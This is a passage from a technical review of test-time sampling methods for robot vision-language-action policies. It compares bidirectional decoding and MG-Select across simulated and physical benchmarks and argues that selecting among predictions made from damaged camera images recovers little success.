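For each policy, the comparison uses only the three samples closest to the previous decision, so that it does not mix different ways of doing the task. The robot executes the candidate with the lowest sum of backward and forward losses. Suppose the candidate above has a total distance of 4 from the strong samples and 12 from the weak ones. With N = 16, its forward loss is −0.5, which added to its backward loss of 1.75 gives 1.25. Another candidate stays closer to the old plan, with a backward loss of 1.0, but it is closer to the weak samples than to the strong ones and has a forward loss of 0.5. Its sum is 1.5, so the robot executes the first candidate.

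Across seven simulated tasks, the method improved the success of Diffusion Policy, a policy that also generates chunks from random noise, by 32% in relative terms. Averaging each new chunk with the previous one lowered success on two of the seven tasks. Combining the two methods produced a 46% gain, more than either produced alone.

The baseline in that comparison sampled a new chunk at every step and executed only its first action, which is often a poor way to run a chunking policy. Liu and colleagues showed this effect with a different policy, VQ-BeT, which had to push a T-shaped block into place while they added random noise to its executed movements. The table shows success rates (%).

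| How the robot executes chunks | No noise | Noise level 1.0 | Noise level 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chunk, one sample | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| Whole chunk, bidirectional decoding | 66.1 | 31.4 | 16.0 |
| New chunk every step, one sample | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| New chunk every step, bidirectional decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Without noise, executing whole chunks from single samples worked better than running bidirectional decoding at every step. Bidirectional decoding was most useful when the arm did not move as commanded and frequent replanning helped. When a physical robot arm had to pick up a cup moving on a string, bidirectional decoding succeeded at least twice as often as the other methods, with 20 attempts per method.

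These tests provide little evidence about damaged images. Noise in the movements pushes the arm off course, but the camera still shows where the arm went, so the next prediction can correct the error. A blurred lens may make every new prediction wrong, even when the arm is in the right place.

### Bidirectional decoding on damaged images

Lee and colleagues tested bidirectional decoding on the same LIBERO-10 tasks and image damage as SALT. They sampled 16 candidates and used early checkpoints of SmolVLA and GR00T as the weak policies. The table shows success rates (%), each measured over 200 episodes except the averages.

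| Images | SmolVLA, frozen | With bidirectional decoding | GR00T, frozen | With bidirectional decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.5 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 63.0 | 76.5 | 79.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0 | 27.0 | 46.0 | 53.0 |
| Zoom blur | 29.0 | 32.5 | 53.0 | 60.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.5 | 57.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 46.0 | 50.5 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Average, damaged | 43.9 | 46.0 | 58.7 | 63.1 |

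The method recovered about 8% of the success rate that SmolVLA lost to the damage and 19% of what GR00T lost. Success rates from two independent sets of 1,000 episodes would differ by a couple of points by chance, so SmolVLA's gain of 2.1 points may not be real. GR00T's gain of 4.4 points is more convincing, especially as success rose under all five kinds of damage.

The shared bias would predict a small gain, although choosing among samples can in principle do better than averaging them. In the example with b = 2 and σ = 1, the lowest of 16 samples lies on average about 1.8 below their centre, so it is wrong by only about 0.2. A rule with access to the right answer could pick that sample. But a chunk contains dozens of numbers, and no single sample is likely to be right in all of them. If the samples are nearly identical, with σ = 0.1, even the best is wrong by about 1.8.

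Bidirectional decoding also loses its clean reference by the second replan from damaged images, because it compares candidates only with the last chunk it chose, which by then came from a damaged image. That chunk was the candidate closest to the clean plan, so some of the correction may carry over.

It is unclear why GR00T gained more than SmolVLA. The length of the old plan can't explain it, because SmolVLA's plans are much longer and, with ρ = 0.5, the first eight steps carry more than 99% of the weight. GR00T's samples may have been more varied, but Lee and colleagues do not report this.

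On the physical arm, bidirectional decoding succeeded in 32 of 240 trials with disturbed images, compared with 21 for the frozen policy and 47 for SALT. Its 11 extra successes over the frozen policy could be due to chance, and nine of them came from the drawer task, in fog or with the overhead camera covered.

This small benefit came with a long delay. Each replan took about 4.5 seconds for SmolVLA and 3.4 seconds for GR00T, or 33.7 and 24.3 times as long as with the frozen policy. The robot then executed eight actions, which last 0.4 seconds in the simulator, so a robot that waited for each replan would stand still about nine tenths of the time.

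Liu and colleagues measured only a doubling in delay, from 13.2 to 25.9 ms for 16 samples, but they used VQ-BeT, which is fast, and processed the samples together. Lee and colleagues' method needs 16 chunks from each of two models, and that total of 32 is close to the 33.7-fold increase in delay they measured for SmolVLA. Their implementation may therefore have produced the chunks one after another, in which case processing them together could shorten the delay considerably. The second model would still take up memory, and anyone who downloads a finished policy without its early checkpoints would first have to train a weak model to use as the second.

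### MG-Select: measuring confidence by hiding some of the input

Masking Distribution Guided Selection (MG-Select) selects the candidate action the policy is most confident in. Jang, Kim and colleagues (*Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025) designed it for policies that, like OpenVLA, give a probability to every possible value of each action token.

MG-Select first samples several candidates, usually four. For each one, it runs the policy again with the instruction, the robot's joint state or both hidden, which gives a less certain reference distribution Q. It then measures how far the normal distribution P is from Q using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

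KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(v) × log(Q(v) / P(v)), summed over all token values v

Suppose a token can only mean "left" or "right", and without the instruction the policy gives each a probability of 50%. If the instruction changes the probabilities to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.51. If it changes them only to 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.02. MG-Select adds up the divergences over the first five tokens, and the robot executes the candidate with the highest total. In the policy Jang and colleagues mainly used, these tokens describe the overall shape of the movement.

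That policy was π0-FAST, a version of π0 that predicts tokens. Their best results also required retraining it with the instruction or joint state sometimes missing, so it could handle missing inputs. The table shows success rates (%) on the 24 RoboCasa tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | π0-FAST | With MG-Select | With MG-Select and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30.9 | 32.0 | 34.6 |
| 100 | 40.2 | 43.7 | 48.1 |
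| 300 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 62.9 |

For a frozen policy, the relevant gains are in the middle column and range from 0.1 to 3.5 points. With retraining, success on the eight pick-and-place tasks rose from 5.3% to 14.2% after 30 demonstrations. Jang and colleagues report this as a 168% relative gain, but the robot still failed about six times out of seven.

Retraining accounts for part of the gain in the last column. With 100 demonstrations, the retrained policy succeeded in 42.7% of episodes when it always took the most probable token and 43.8% with one random sample. Using the hidden-input reference to choose among four samples raised this to 48.1%. Choosing the most probable of the four reached 46.8%, so the reference added only about a point to a much simpler rule. Larger sets of candidates gave no consistent improvement, and the success rate with 64 was 48.4%.

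Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. Average success on LIBERO rose from 92.0% to 93.1% for π0-FAST and from 69.1% to 71.7% for OpenVLA. On SimplerEnv it rose from 46.9% to 50.3%, close to the 50.7% that RoboMonkey's trained verifier reached with the same number of candidates. MG-Select needed 880 ms per prediction, compared with 1,195 ms for the verifier and 616 ms for the policy alone.

Another SimplerEnv result casts doubt on how much the selection contributed there. When MG-Select used only the first token, success was 52.1%, higher than when it used five. But the candidates have not yet diverged at the first token, so they all have the same distribution there. The formula therefore gives them all the same score, and the choice is arbitrary. The gain on this benchmark probably came from the retraining or from chance. Jang and colleagues also searched for the best settings on each benchmark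 and reported the best result, as Kwok and colleagues did for RoboMonkey.

On a physical Franka arm, MG-Select with retraining succeeded in 46 of 96 attempts at familiar tasks, compared with 36 for π0-FAST. With two unfamiliar objects and no retraining, it succeeded in 23 of 32 attempts, compared with 17. Either difference could be due to chance, but together they make a real improvement more likely.

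### Why MG-Select can't recognise a bad image

MG-Select hides the instruction and the joint state but never the camera image. With the instruction hidden, its score is

KL(policy given image and state ‖ policy given image, state and instruction)

A damaged image therefore affects both distributions, and the score measures only how much the instruction changed the prediction. Suppose the robot has to pick up a red block on the right, with a blue one on the left. On a clear image, the instruction raises the probability of "right" from 50% to 90%, which gives a score of 0.51. In poor light, the policy might mistake the blue block for the red one and raise "left" to 90% instead. The score is still 0.51, although the arm is heading for the wrong block.

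Hiding the joint state has the same problem. Joint readings stay accurate when the camera fails, so a candidate that relies on them more might be slightly safer, but they don't show where the block is. Hiding the image instead would measure how strongly the image influenced the action, but a misleading image can influence it as strongly as a good one.

If the damage is so severe that the policy can no longer distinguish any objects, the instruction may stop affecting its actions, and every candidate's score will then fall towards zero. An unusually low score could therefore be used to decide whether to act, but MG-Select executes the highest-scoring candidate, however low its score.

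Other rules without a trained verifier have a similar weakness. *DiVeR* (2026) describes KDPE, which picks the candidate most typical of the policy's samples. If blur has shifted most of the samples, the most typical one has shifted too, and KDPE may discard the correct one as unusual.

Jang and colleagues' experiments don't test this argument about MG-Select, which is based on the method's formula, because they used only undamaged images. Their unfamiliar tasks changed the objects and the scene, but the camera still recorded both clearly. The closest evidence comes from TokenPB, which scores candidates by the policy's own token probabilities. It raised success on LIBERO-Plus by only 0.4 points, but that benchmark mixes image damage with many other changes.

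Lee and colleagues' results for bidirectional decoding are the most direct evidence that choosing among predictions from a damaged image recovers little. It would be simple to test MG-Select similarly, by giving the policy a clean and a blurred copy of the same frame and checking whether the scores fall when the predicted movement is wrong. If the scores stayed equally high, MG-Select could not distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct actions.
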